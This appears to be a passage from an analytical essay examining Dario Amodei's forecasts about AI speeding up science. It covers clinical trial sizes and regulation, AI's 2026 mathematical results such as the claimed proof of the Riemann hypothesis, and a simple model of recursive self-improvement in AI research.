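In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei speculated that trials might take one year once AI designs better drugs. Ruxandra Teslo, who co-founded the Clinical Trial Abundance project, replied in Asimov Press that he was confusing a trial's chance of success with its speed. She is right that confidence alone doesn't save time, since a company could be certain that its drug had a small effect and still need 800 patients to demonstrate it. But a larger effect does save time, so much of his argument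 still holds. He needs evidence that AI-designed drugs have larger effects, and there is little so far. Roland reports that AI-enabled programmes at small companies have done unusually well in Phase I but only as well as others in Phase II, where most drugs fail.

### What a larger effect does not shorten

Small trials miss rare side effects. If none of N people who take a drug has a particular side effect, researchers can be 95% confident only that its true rate is below about 3/N. With 25 people on the drug, that limit is 12%, so the trial could easily miss a harm that affects one patient in twenty. Ruling out a harm that affects one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 people. Some harms are therefore discovered only after approval. According to RAPS's *This Week*, a bulletin for regulatory specialists, the FDA recently warned of a rare eye condition linked to GLP-1 drugs, which are widely used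 for diabetes and weight loss.

How much this matters depends on who takes the drug. A patient with months to live may reasonably accept an unknown one-in-a-thousand risk, but a healthy 40-year-old taking a pill to prevent Alzheimer's probably shouldn't. Many of Amodei's predictions are about prevention, as in the second case.

Some outcomes are also rare or slow to appear. Teslo gives the example of osteoporosis, which weakens bones. A rat model predicts the effects of osteoporosis drugs well, and 83.7% of Phase III trials for these drugs succeed, compared with 57.8% across all diseases. Yet only two drugs remain in late-stage development. A Phase III trial usually has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years to record enough fractures, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion.

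Such a trial would need hundreds of patients even if the drug prevented every fracture. Suppose 2% of untreated patients would break a bone during the trial. For an 80% chance of a convincing result, researchers need to expect about eight fractures in the comparison group, which takes about 400 patients, and they need another 400 to take the drug. If the drug prevented only half the fractures, each group would need about 2,400 patients.

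Ageing is the extreme case, which is why Amodei emphasizes biomarkers so much. Teslo points out that without them, a trial would have to follow large numbers of people for decades.

### The COVID-19 vaccines

Amodei cites the mRNA vaccines as an example of a treatment that moved quickly because it worked. He says regulators approved them in nine months and arguably should have done so in about two. Volunteers received the first injections in the spring of 2020, and the FDA authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech and Moderna vaccines for emergency use that December. It fully approved the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine in August 2021.

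The Pfizer–BioNTech trial enrolled more than 43,000 people. Researchers counted 162 cases of COVID-19 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group, which makes the vaccine about 95% effective. Even with such a large effect, the trial had to be very large because fewer than one in a hundred people on the placebo fell ill. It finished quickly because the virus was spreading fast and tens of thousands of people volunteered within months.

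Other conditions were unusual too. Scientists had worked on mRNA for decades and on related coronaviruses for years. Governments paid for factories and doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, companies overlapped phases they would normally run in sequence, and regulators reviewed data as it came in. Money and political attention could reproduce much of this for other diseases, but researchers testing a drug to prevent Alzheimer's would still have to wait to see whether participants developed the disease.

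Urgency alone did not ensure that COVID-19 treatments were authorised quickly. *Accelerated therapeutic development during COVID-19* found that treatments took between 92 and 1,154 days to go from the declaration of an international emergency to emergency authorisation. The studies of them took up to 909 days, while regulatory review took at most 271.

Two months would have been much riskier than nine. Two months after the first injections, researchers had early antibody results from a few volunteers and no evidence that any vaccine prevented illness. They could have looked for that evidence sooner by deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers, which would have raised ethical problems. In hindsight, relying on the antibody results would have saved many lives. But a third mRNA vaccine, from the German company CureVac, also produced antibodies in early trials and was only 48% effective, partly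 because it faced newer variants.

### Narrow pipes

Even if trials were faster, the number of drugs the system can handle at once would still be a problem. Clark told Axios that today's institutions have "very, very narrow pipes" for new drug candidates, and asked how to widen them before AI produces an abundance. *The Pharmaceutical Industry in 2025* reports that the FDA has recently approved about 50 new drugs a year, already twice its average for 2000 to 2010.

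Approving 500 drugs a year, ten times as many as now, would take about 7,500 drugs entering Phase I each year at today's success rate. If half of all candidates succeeded, it would take only 1,000. Better drugs would therefore relieve the pressure on trial sites and patients, though the FDA would still have ten times as many successful applications to review. The increase has not started yet. BioSpace's *Pharma Pipeline Stalls for First Time in Decades* reports that Citeline thinks the number of drugs in development has probably been fairly flat for several years.

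Amodei made Clark's point in more detail in June 2026. He said getting through the FDA's or EMA's pipeline typically takes seven to eight years, and warned that AI would "jam or overload" the system without reform. He worries more about medical regulators holding back progress than about their missing serious risks. He wants stricter regulation for AI itself, because he expects its dangers to arrive quickly and to be unlike anything regulators have handled.

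His main proposal is that agencies should decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept new methods, so that companies can use the methods as soon as they work. Some of these methods would replace experiments with simulation. An AI model might predict how the body absorbs and breaks down a drug, which doses to try, or whether the drug is toxic enough to rule out, so that companies need not test it in several animal species. The animal tests are themselves an imperfect standard, and *Need for NAMs* uses more than half a century of failed drugs to argue for alternatives.

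The alternatives are still unproven. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* describes PrOCTOR, an older model that scored 0.83 at predicting toxicity. This means that, given one toxic drug and one safe one, it would rate the toxic one as more dangerous 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That could help a company choose between candidates, but it isn't good enough to replace a safety test.

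Amodei also suggests synthetic control arms, in which researchers compare treated patients with records of past patients or with a model's predictions, instead of recruiting a full comparison group. If researchers knew exactly how untreated patients would fare, detecting an effect of d standard deviations would take only about 8/d² patients in total instead of 32/d², or 200 instead of 800 for an effect of 0.2. But the comparison can be biased. If the past patients were sicker by 0.2 standard deviations, a useless drug would appear to have an effect of 0.2, and recruiting more patients would make that wrong result look more certain without correcting it.

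He proposes surrogate endpoints for diseases that progress slowly. These are early measurements that stand in for the outcome patients care about, such as blood pressure for strokes. He also wants more flexible accelerated approval for treatments that "work really well out of the blue", and says countries could speed up testing by aligning their approval rules.

### What regulators have done

Regulators have taken up several of these ideas, some of them before Amodei's June essay. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on using AI to support drug applications, and that April it announced a plan to phase out animal tests for monoclonal antibodies, a large class of drugs. In March 2025 the EMA endorsed its first AI tool for use in trials, which helps pathologists read liver biopsies. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would speed up the approval of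 trials, and in January 2026 the EMA and FDA published common principles for using AI in drug development.

The US health department followed in July with Operation Trialblazer, a plan to speed up early trials by modernising regulation and improving patients' access. *HHS plan to speed drug research won’t remove ‘self-inflicted’ delays* (Bilodeau, 2026) quotes Francisco Beca of QuantHealth, an AI company that works on trials, who calls the plan a step in the right direction but says that companies often design their trials badly. Speeding up a badly designed trial does not improve its results. In October the FDA added a framework for reviewing rare-disease drugs. An analyst quoted in *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs* (Jensen, 2026) said it could make approval less of a "guessing game" for investors. In November the agency announced a programme to help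 companies sell their products in other countries, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*.

Teslo would go further with early trials. In Australia, most can begin once an ethics committee approves them, and researchers only have to notify the regulator, which can still inspect or stop a study. In informal interviews, people in the industry told her that sites there start giving patients drugs about twice as fast as American ones. The scheme shows that a country can remove one layer of review without giving up oversight.

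The FDA is short of staff. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the agency had more than 1,000 vacancies in November after a mass departure of staff in 2025. That month the agency also shelved a controversial voucher programme that had promised some companies much faster reviews. The commissioner, Marty Makary, resigned in May. *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026) reports that his acting successor was due to leave on 4 December and be replaced by another acting commissioner. AI may help the remaining reviewers read applications faster, but an agency that keeps changing leaders will struggle to write lasting standards for simulated evidence.

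### The case against loosening standards

Surrogate endpoints have sometimes worked very well. In the 1990s, regulators approved HIV drugs for reducing the amount of virus in the blood, and patients did live longer.

Relying on indirect measures of health has also killed people. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because people with such heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. In a large trial reported in 1989, two of the drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats but more than doubled the death rate. In a 1990 trial, fluoride raised the density of women's spines by about a third over four years, but it did not significantly reduce spinal fractures, and the women who took it had more fractures elsewhere.

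In both cases the surrogate predicted what happened to untreated people, but the drug changed the surrogate without fixing the underlying problem, or did harm in some other way. Surrogates are least reliable for new kinds of drugs, such as the entirely new forms of therapy Amodei expects AI to create, because researchers have checked the surrogates only against older drugs.

When regulators approve a drug on a surrogate endpoint, they usually require a follow-up trial as a safeguard. Companies have often finished these trials late, and patients have little reason to risk getting a placebo when their doctor can already prescribe the drug.

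Delay also harms patients, though the harm is harder to see. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research, which found that blood cancers attracted 112% more private investment than solid tumours. The FDA accepted surrogates in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers but only about half of those for solid tumours. The study attributed the difference in investment to how long companies had to wait before they could sell a drug. Requiring long trials can mean that nobody develops a treatment. Checking a surrogate properly is slow too. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to get regulators to accept bone density as a surrogate, much of it spent on gathering scattered data and finding money rather than on science.

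If AI produces drugs that work as well as Amodei expects, ordinary trials will often show this quickly, and regulators will have less need to relax their standards. The pressure to relax those standards will be strongest for ageing and slowly progressing diseases, where a mistake could take decades to notice.

### Poor countries and governance

An approved drug may still not reach everyone who needs it. Amodei says medicine has an unusually good record on this, because people generally use drugs once companies have developed them. He is less confident about poor countries, where corruption, weak institutions and distrust can stop good treatments from reaching people. He guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI arriving.

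Better technology could make that easier. A one-time malaria vaccine is simpler to deliver than treatment for every infection, and altering mosquitoes so that they can't carry the disease might not require reaching patients at all. HIV treatment, however, spread slowly. Effective drug combinations arrived in 1996, but in 2010 only about a quarter of people with HIV worldwide were taking them. High prices, weak health systems and guidelines that reserved treatment for sicker patients all limited access.

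Amodei describes a "dream scenario" in which the developing world's economy grows 20% a year, half from better economic decisions made with AI's help and half from the spread of new technology. He says this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person in five to ten years. Starting from his figure of $2,000 a person, 20% growth gives about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, close to China's $13,000 or so. But his 20% is growth in total output, and the region's population grows by about 2.5% a year, so income per person would reach only about $9,700 after ten years.

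Amodei cites East Asia as a precedent. Several economies there grew by about 10% a year in the late 20th century, largely by exporting manufactured goods. Automation may prevent countries that have not yet industrialised from growing the same way. Amodei acknowledges this problem but doesn't resolve it.

He is even more doubtful about peace and democracy. He sees "no strong reason" to think AI will favour them as he expects it to favour health. Both sides in a conflict can use AI, whereas a cure has no opponent trying to defeat it, and autocrats can use AI for propaganda and surveillance. He proposes that a coalition of democracies gain a lead in AI by controlling the supply of chips, then share the benefits with countries that join. He hopes that, if this plan succeeds, free information will weaken authoritarian governments and AI will make courts and public services fairer.

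That plan depends on democracies using their advantage well. In June 2026 Amodei warned that AI might soon be too capable to entrust fully to governments or companies, and called for checks on both.

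## Which sciences AI has sped up so far

If experiments, data and institutions hold science back, AI should first speed up the fields that need them least. Mathematicians need no cells, patients or permits, so mathematics should be well ahead of biology.

In 2026, AI settled mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. Its contributions to mathematics had still been modest in mid-2025. A team of mathematicians had tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and improves programs, on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), by late May 2025 it had slightly improved on the best known result for 23 of them, matched it for 36 and fallen short on the rest. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a member of the team, said that an expert might have got any one of those results with a few months' work.

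### Five famous problems

| Problem | What AI showed | Month in 2026 | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture | False | May | Mathematicians verified and rewrote the proof |
| Jacobian conjecture | False in three or more dimensions | July | A short calculation |
| Polynomial Hirsch conjecture | False | November | Proof-checking software |
| Strongly polynomial linear programming | A suitable algorithm exists | November | Proof-checking software |
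| Riemann hypothesis | True | November | Several independent proof checkers |

The unit distance problem asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. In 1946 Paul Erdős found a rescaled grid that does slightly better, and he came to believe that no arrangement could do much better than that. He conjectured that for any positive ε, however small, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its internal models had found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, for a fixed δ above zero. (Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014.)

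Erdős's grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are integers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with larger and larger number systems, whose extra symmetries give more pairs of points at distance one. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) verified the proof and published a simpler version in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. In that paper, Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, explains why people had missed the proof. A mathematician would have had to spend a long time on the problem, try to disprove something Erdős believed, persist with unpromising number systems, and know a specialised branch of number theory well. Few people would meet all four conditions. Bloom thinks AI often succeeds through superhuman patience and a very wide knowledge of techniques.

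The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. It holds that if such a map is reversible near every point, it is reversible as a whole. In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample that came from work with the company's model Claude Fable. It fits on three lines:

F₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

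F₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches volume near a point, is −2 everywhere, so the map is reversible near every point. But it isn't reversible as a whole, because it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0).

Anyone can confirm this by hand, but finding the map was much harder. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, counts 1,329 coefficients that must all vanish for the determinant to be constant. A general polynomial of this size has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so he thinks brute force would have been very unlikely to succeed. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, also checked the map with proof software. The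 conjecture remains open in two dimensions.

Two of the November results concern linear programming, a method for choosing the best combination of many quantities under limits, such as the cheapest way to supply a chain of shops. The allowed combinations form a shape with flat faces, and the best one is at a corner. The simplex method, from the 1940s, finds it by moving along the edges from corner to corner. Sophie Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that Warren Hirsch asked whether n − d steps are always enough on a shape with n faces in d dimensions. In 2010 Francisco Santos constructed a shape that needs 5% more. Researchers then asked whether some polynomial in n and d is always enough.

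A 57-page paper that OpenAI released on 24 November disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. It constructs shapes on which the shortest route along the edges between some corners is longer than any polynomial allows. In the same batch, OpenAI published a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, meaning that the number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the numbers have. Together, the two results show that linear programming can be solved quickly, but not always by walking along the edges, because some corners have no short route between them. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, reports that software checked the proofs before any person did. Gil Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, writes that AI has produced major results in every area of mathematics,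 many of them on questions he had posed or studied himself.

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about how regularly the primes are spaced. A formula estimates the number of primes below x, and its error depends on the zeros of the zeta function, which are complex numbers. If no zero has a real part above θ, the error is at most about x^θ, ignoring small factors. The hypothesis implies that θ is 1/2, the lowest possible value. There are about 2 × 10¹⁸ primes below 10²⁰, and the hypothesis limits the error in the formula's estimate to roughly 10¹⁰.

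AI reached the proof in stages. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), published on 10 August, describes a failed attempt that still raised the proven minimum share of zeros that satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. On 6 October OpenAI released 377 results, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which sets θ at some fixed value below 1. The mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) that most consequences of the full hypothesis follow from this weaker one. On 20 November Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof of the full hypothesis.

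His proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, reports that volunteers had confirmed that the formal statement matches the hypothesis, that the code compiles, and that it proves exactly that statement. They also ran the proof through several checkers written by different people in different programming languages, because a bug in one is unlikely to recur in all the others.

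### A shortage of readers

Nobody yet understands the proof. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, quotes Alpöge calling his attempt at a written version an "unreadable travesty of slop". The attempt passed 250,000 pages, which would take a mathematician 68 years to read at ten pages a day.

Other recent proofs are easier to follow. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks three AI-assisted results from the same day by how well people have understood them. A readable proof about the Euler equations for ideal fluids comes first. A proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for real fluids comes second; its strategy is clear, but the paper needs more work. The Riemann proof comes last.

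Computer scientists have too many papers to review, and the papers are too long. By November 2026 the public list for STOC 2027, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, showed 1,665 submissions, up from about 800 at earlier editions. If each paper needs three reviews, reviewers have to write about 5,000 instead of 2,400. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, the programme committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee now allows each author at most five submissions and requires a video in which an author explains the work. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) alone lists 188 papers on computer science, combinatorics and related subjects from the October release, and warns that some results without a Lean proof could have problems.

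How much this matters depends on what people want from a proof. Mathematicians had already proved many theorems that assumed the Riemann hypothesis, and they all became certain once the proof passed its checks, without anyone reading it. But a famous problem is often valuable mainly for the ideas people develop while solving it. On 3 September, Tao (2026) warned that an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem could spoil it as a source of further advances while doing little to change weather forecasting. Five days later, OpenAI announced a solution. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* called it only the second solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems.

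Even a written proof may help readers less than it seems to. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. Readers of the written proof are therefore studying an argument that the computer did not check.

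AI can help with reading too, so this limit may ease. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. A colleague had been reading it for months. Torres reports that within about eight hours several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Number theorists also worked out much of the quasi-Riemann proof within two weeks, partly because it combines well-known ideas. The full Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, so it will probably take much longer.

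### Proteins, drugs and laboratory work

Laboratory scientists have not had a comparable year. One of the most impressive recent results is in protein design. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (24 November 2026) that its general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Specialised biology models helped supply the sequences and choose candidates. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding to all five target molecules, and about 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News's summary of a report in *Nature*.

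That is a useful rate. If each design has an independent 11% chance of binding, 20 designs give a 90% chance of at least one success:

1 − 0.89²⁰ ≈ 0.90

It is not a record, however. In 2023 David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington reported a 19% success rate across five targets for RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model, although the two teams may not have counted success in the same way. OpenAI's advance is that a general model can now do much of a specialist's work. Someone still has to make and test each protein, and one that binds its target may be unstable, harmful or useless as a medicine.

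AI-designed drugs have been in testing for longer. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the target and the molecule for rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. The company says it had a candidate drug in about 18 months, which usually takes several years. A Phase II trial in China then enrolled 71 patients, and *Nature Medicine* published the results in June 2025. Over 12 weeks, the 18 patients on the highest daily dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while the 17 on a placebo lost an average of 20. A comparison between groups this small can reliably detect only effects of about one standard deviation or more, so a larger trial is needed to confirm the benefit.

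Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that Takeda bought from Nimbus Therapeutics, has got further in trials. Takeda announced in December 2025 that the drug had beaten a placebo in two Phase III trials totaling about 1,800 patients. It is a borderline case of AI drug design because its designers relied heavily on physics simulations as well as machine learning. Recursion found another drug, REC-994, by using AI to screen existing compounds, and tested it in 62 people with abnormal blood vessels in the brain. Early signs of benefit did not last, and the company dropped the drug in May 2025.

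AI has shortened the work before clinical trials but not the trials. Suppose a company cuts five years of early research to two and a half, and the drug then takes the usual ten years to get from its first trial to approval. The whole process falls from 15 years to 12.5, so it is only 1.2 times as fast.

Anthropic's own work in the life sciences has mostly sped up analysis and paperwork. In October 2025 it launched Claude for Life Sciences, which connects Claude to laboratory records, genomics software and databases of papers. In January 2026 it added tools for planning clinical trials. That month it described Biomni, a Stanford research agent that uses Claude. Biomni took 20 minutes to analyse data on which genes are linked to a trait, work that can take months. The partnerships with the Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute followed in February and were meant to reduce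 similar delays. The time savings are large, but biologists still have to collect the samples beforehand and test the suggested genes afterwards. Amodei's forecast was about biology, but Anthropic's most striking scientific results of 2026 were in mathematics.

| Field | What AI has sped up | What has kept closer to its old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Finding proofs and counterexamples | Understanding long proofs |
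| Theoretical computer science | Finding results and writing papers | Reviewing papers |
| Protein design | Proposing candidates | Making and testing proteins |
| Drug development | Choosing targets and designing molecules | Testing drugs in patients |
| Biological data analysis | Searching data and papers | Collecting samples and running experiments |

### Other explanations for the pattern

The pattern fits Amodei's argument, but mathematics might have come first because it is easier to train models on. OpenAI calls mathematics a good test of reasoning because the problems are precise and people can check the proofs. Those qualities also help in training, where a developer can let a model attempt millions of problems and reward it for correct answers. Software can judge many of those answers quickly. In biology, one answer may require a three-month experiment, so models might be worse at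 the subject, even on questions that need no experiment, because they have had less practice with reliable feedback.

Philosophy can help separate the two explanations, because philosophers need no laboratories but have no quick way to check an answer. If experiments were the main obstacle, AI should have transformed philosophy too. Nothing like the mathematical results of 2026 has happened there, which suggests that easy checking matters a great deal. This test is weak, though, since philosophers rarely agree that a question has been settled. However, OpenAI says the model that disproved the unit distance conjecture was a general one, not trained specifically for mathematics. If its skill at long arguments carries over to biology, that field could benefit without a huge supply of new experiments to train on.

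Laboratories have also had less time to adopt AI. A mathematician can use a new model on the day it comes out, whereas a laboratory may have to buy robots, change its procedures and retrain its staff. Slow adoption can't explain everything, because Insilico and Recursion have used AI for more than a decade and their drugs still go through trials at an ordinary pace, although the AI they had for most of that time was much weaker. A drug designed with a model from late 2026 would be unlikely to reach patients before 2028, so the trial results so far are little evidence of what current models can do for medicine.

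Some of the mathematical problems may also have been easier than they looked. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that people spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard, so easy solutions can go unnoticed. Erdős's problems provide some support for this. Of the roughly 1,000 on Bloom's website, about 380 had solutions by September 2025, and people and AI solved about 50 more in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. Several of the new solutions were no harder than challenging homework. If AI is mostly solving neglected problems, progress in mathematics will slow again when those run out.

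That explanation fits the unit distance conjecture better than the Riemann hypothesis. In May, in his contribution to the paper by Alon and colleagues, the mathematician Timothy Gowers suggested that AI might have an advantage on problems that an expert could solve with a few short hints. He bet that this would soon change, and that AI would produce results that people would find hard to explain away. Six months later, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had worked on for 167 years. Torres notes, however, that Alpöge guided Claude for months on the proof, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt.

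### How to recognise a tenfold rate in biology

Counting papers would be a poor test of Amodei's forecast. Submissions to STOC doubled, but that doesn't show that computer scientists learned twice as much. It would be better to measure the steps in his argument, from new techniques to better drugs to faster approvals. The dates below assume that powerful AI arrives in 2028, and should be moved back if it arrives later. The thresholds are rough judgements.

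| Measure | Recent figure | Evidence for | Evidence against | Judge by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major new techniques and discoveries | About one a year | Eight or more a year | Three or fewer a year | 2031 |
| Phase II success of AI-designed drugs | 28% for all drugs | At least 50% | Still about 30% | 2031 |
| Time from first trial to approval | Median of ten years | Several AI-designed drugs take under three years | None does | 2033 |

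The effect should appear first in new techniques, because laboratories can use a microscope or a gene-editing method without first testing it in patients. Biologists would need to agree beforehand on what counts as a major discovery, because a discovery's importance may take years to become clear. A burst of discoveries in the first year or two could come from clearing a backlog, so the rate in the third year would be more informative.

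Phase II success is a better measure of whether AI can model disease well enough to help patients. If the true success rate for AI-designed drugs were 50%, results from about 35 of them would be enough for an 80% chance of distinguishing it from today's rate of 28%. Companies would have to list their AI-designed drugs before the trials began, and keep abandoned ones on the list, so that they couldn't decide afterwards which drugs AI had designed.

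## How AI research could feed on itself

AI was helped in mathematics by the fact that software can check the answers, and software can check much of AI research too. For example, it can measure whether a new training method gets a better score from the same chips. Unlike mathematics and biology, AI research produces a better researcher when it succeeds.

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that outdid people at every such task could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* traces the name for this process, recursive self-improvement, to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2001.

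People now use the name for very different things. METR (2026), in a note on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports that some writers apply it whenever AI helps to improve AI, and others only when progress becomes faster than exponential. Anthropic reserves it for AI that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. The narrow meaning is more useful, because in the broad sense recursive self-improvement began the first time an engineer asked a chatbot to fix a training script. (The economists avoided the term and wrote about the strength of the feedback instead.)

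### What falls short of it

AI can write nearly all of a company's code without speeding up its research much. Dwarkesh Patel raised this point with Amodei in February 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Compilers, which turn a programmer's instructions into machine code, already write all software in a sense, and nobody concludes that programmers no longer matter. Amodei agreed, calling AI writing 90% of the lines of code "a very weak criterion". He listed several harder ones, such as AI doing all of a software engineer's present tasks, including setting up computers and testing features.

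Making researchers faster is a bigger achievement than writing more code, and doesn't follow automatically from it, because the rest of their work takes as long as before. Researchers can partly make up for this by switching to projects that need more code. METR (2026) allowed for this and estimated that eight times as much code would make someone who used to spend half their time coding about 2.8 times as productive, provided the new code is as valuable as the old. It may not be, since AI can write ten lines where a person would write three.

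AI that runs experiments comes closer still. A researcher might ask which of a hundred changes to a training program helps most, and have AI agents write the code, launch the runs and report the results. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and how to score the answers.

A rough test for recursive self-improvement is whether a better model would still appear if the company's researchers went away for a year. By Anthropic's account, one would not appear yet, so none of these qualifies.

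### What Anthropic's leaders have said about it

In early 2023, Anthropic told potential investors in a pitch deck that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". If this referred to AI research feeding on itself, it is the company's boldest claim on the subject. TechCrunch quoted the deck that April in *Anthropic’s $5B, 4-year plan to take on OpenAI*, and the business newsletter Newcomer obtained the same slides.

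The sentence doesn't explain why the lead would last. Those ahead might use their AI to build better AI, or they might simply earn enough to outspend everyone else on chips. Amodei later gave the first reason. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* quotes him writing in 2025 that, because AI can eventually help to make smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

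In October 2024 Amodei had given the idea much less weight. Footnote 10 of *Machines of Loving Grace* says that powerful AI will probably help create even more powerful AI, but that the effect "will be smaller than you might imagine", because the marginal returns to intelligence diminish. He still expected AI to keep getting smarter quickly, but thought limits other than intelligence would matter more to the speed of science outside AI.

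Amodei had earlier put the feedback loop in a footnote, but in January 2026 he made it part of the opening argument of *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that the loop "has already started" and was gaining speed month by month, and that AI was substantially accelerating Anthropic's work on its next models.

The following month, Patel asked Amodei why, if AI made its developers so productive, the company with the best coding model didn't pull away from the others. The leading companies seemed to swap places every few months. Amodei guessed that coding models were giving a 15 to 20% "total factor speed up", meaning more progress from the same people and chips, compared with perhaps 5% six months earlier. A 5% speedup shortens a year's work to about eleven and a half months, which no rival would notice. By Amodei's estimate, the "substantial" acceleration of January was saving Anthropic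 about one and a half to two months a year.

He expected the gain to keep growing, to something like 10%, then 20%, 25% and 40%, and called this a soft takeoff. He also said a lead might not last, because other companies use Anthropic's models for coding too and Anthropic can't entirely prevent it. A better model may therefore help rivals catch up.

Patel doubted that the gains were real, citing a study in which experienced developers felt faster with AI but were about 20% slower. Amodei answered that Anthropic is under too much commercial pressure to fool itself, and that it sees the results every few months when it launches a model. Launches are weaker evidence than he suggests, because they also depend on how many chips and people the company has added. Better evidence came later in the year. According to a summary by Globaia, METR spent August to October inside Anthropic and estimated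 that the company's models were probably improving at about twice their earlier pace, mostly because of AI.

The 2026 statements mostly repeat the 2024 view with new data. In both years Amodei expected AI to improve quickly and the world to absorb it more slowly. He still doubts that extreme intelligence would add much for some purposes. In a discussion of the LessWrong post *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, a reader quoted him telling the columnist Ross Douthat that a "Machine God" might not be much more effective than a huge number of AI geniuses.

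His view of how much the feedback matters has changed, though, which makes sense because his subject changed too. In 2024 he was writing about cures, which depend on slow work with cells and patients, but by 2026 he was writing about dangers, several of which require only a computer. An AI that becomes much better at breaking into other computers can do harm long before an equally capable AI has finished its first drug trial.

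The investor document is harder to reconcile with the footnote. The two don't strictly conflict, because a company could build an unbeatable lead over its rivals while having only a modest effect on medicine. But the document would have led investors to expect feedback, or something like it, to decide the whole contest, whereas the essay gives the impression that it is a detail.

### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

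AI that improves AI won't necessarily cause an intelligence explosion, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. A simple model shows how this growing difficulty competes with the speedup from better AI.

Let E be all the research anyone has done on AI software so far, and A the software's efficiency, meaning how much useful work it gets out of each chip. Suppose that every doubling of E brings r doublings of A:

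A = Eʳ

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. After E doubles, the workforce is 2ʳ times as large, but the next doubling takes twice as much research as the last one. The time it takes, compared with the last one, is therefore

2 / 2ʳ = 2¹⁻ʳ

Each doubling of research takes half as long as the one before if r is 2, and about 1.4 times as long if r is 0.5. In the table, the first doubling takes a year in both cases.

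| Doubling of research | Months it takes, r = 2 | Efficiency afterwards | Months it takes, r = 0.5 | Efficiency afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 4× | 12 | 1.4× |
| 2nd | 6 | 16× | 17 | 2× |
| 3rd | 3 | 64× | 24 | 2.8× |
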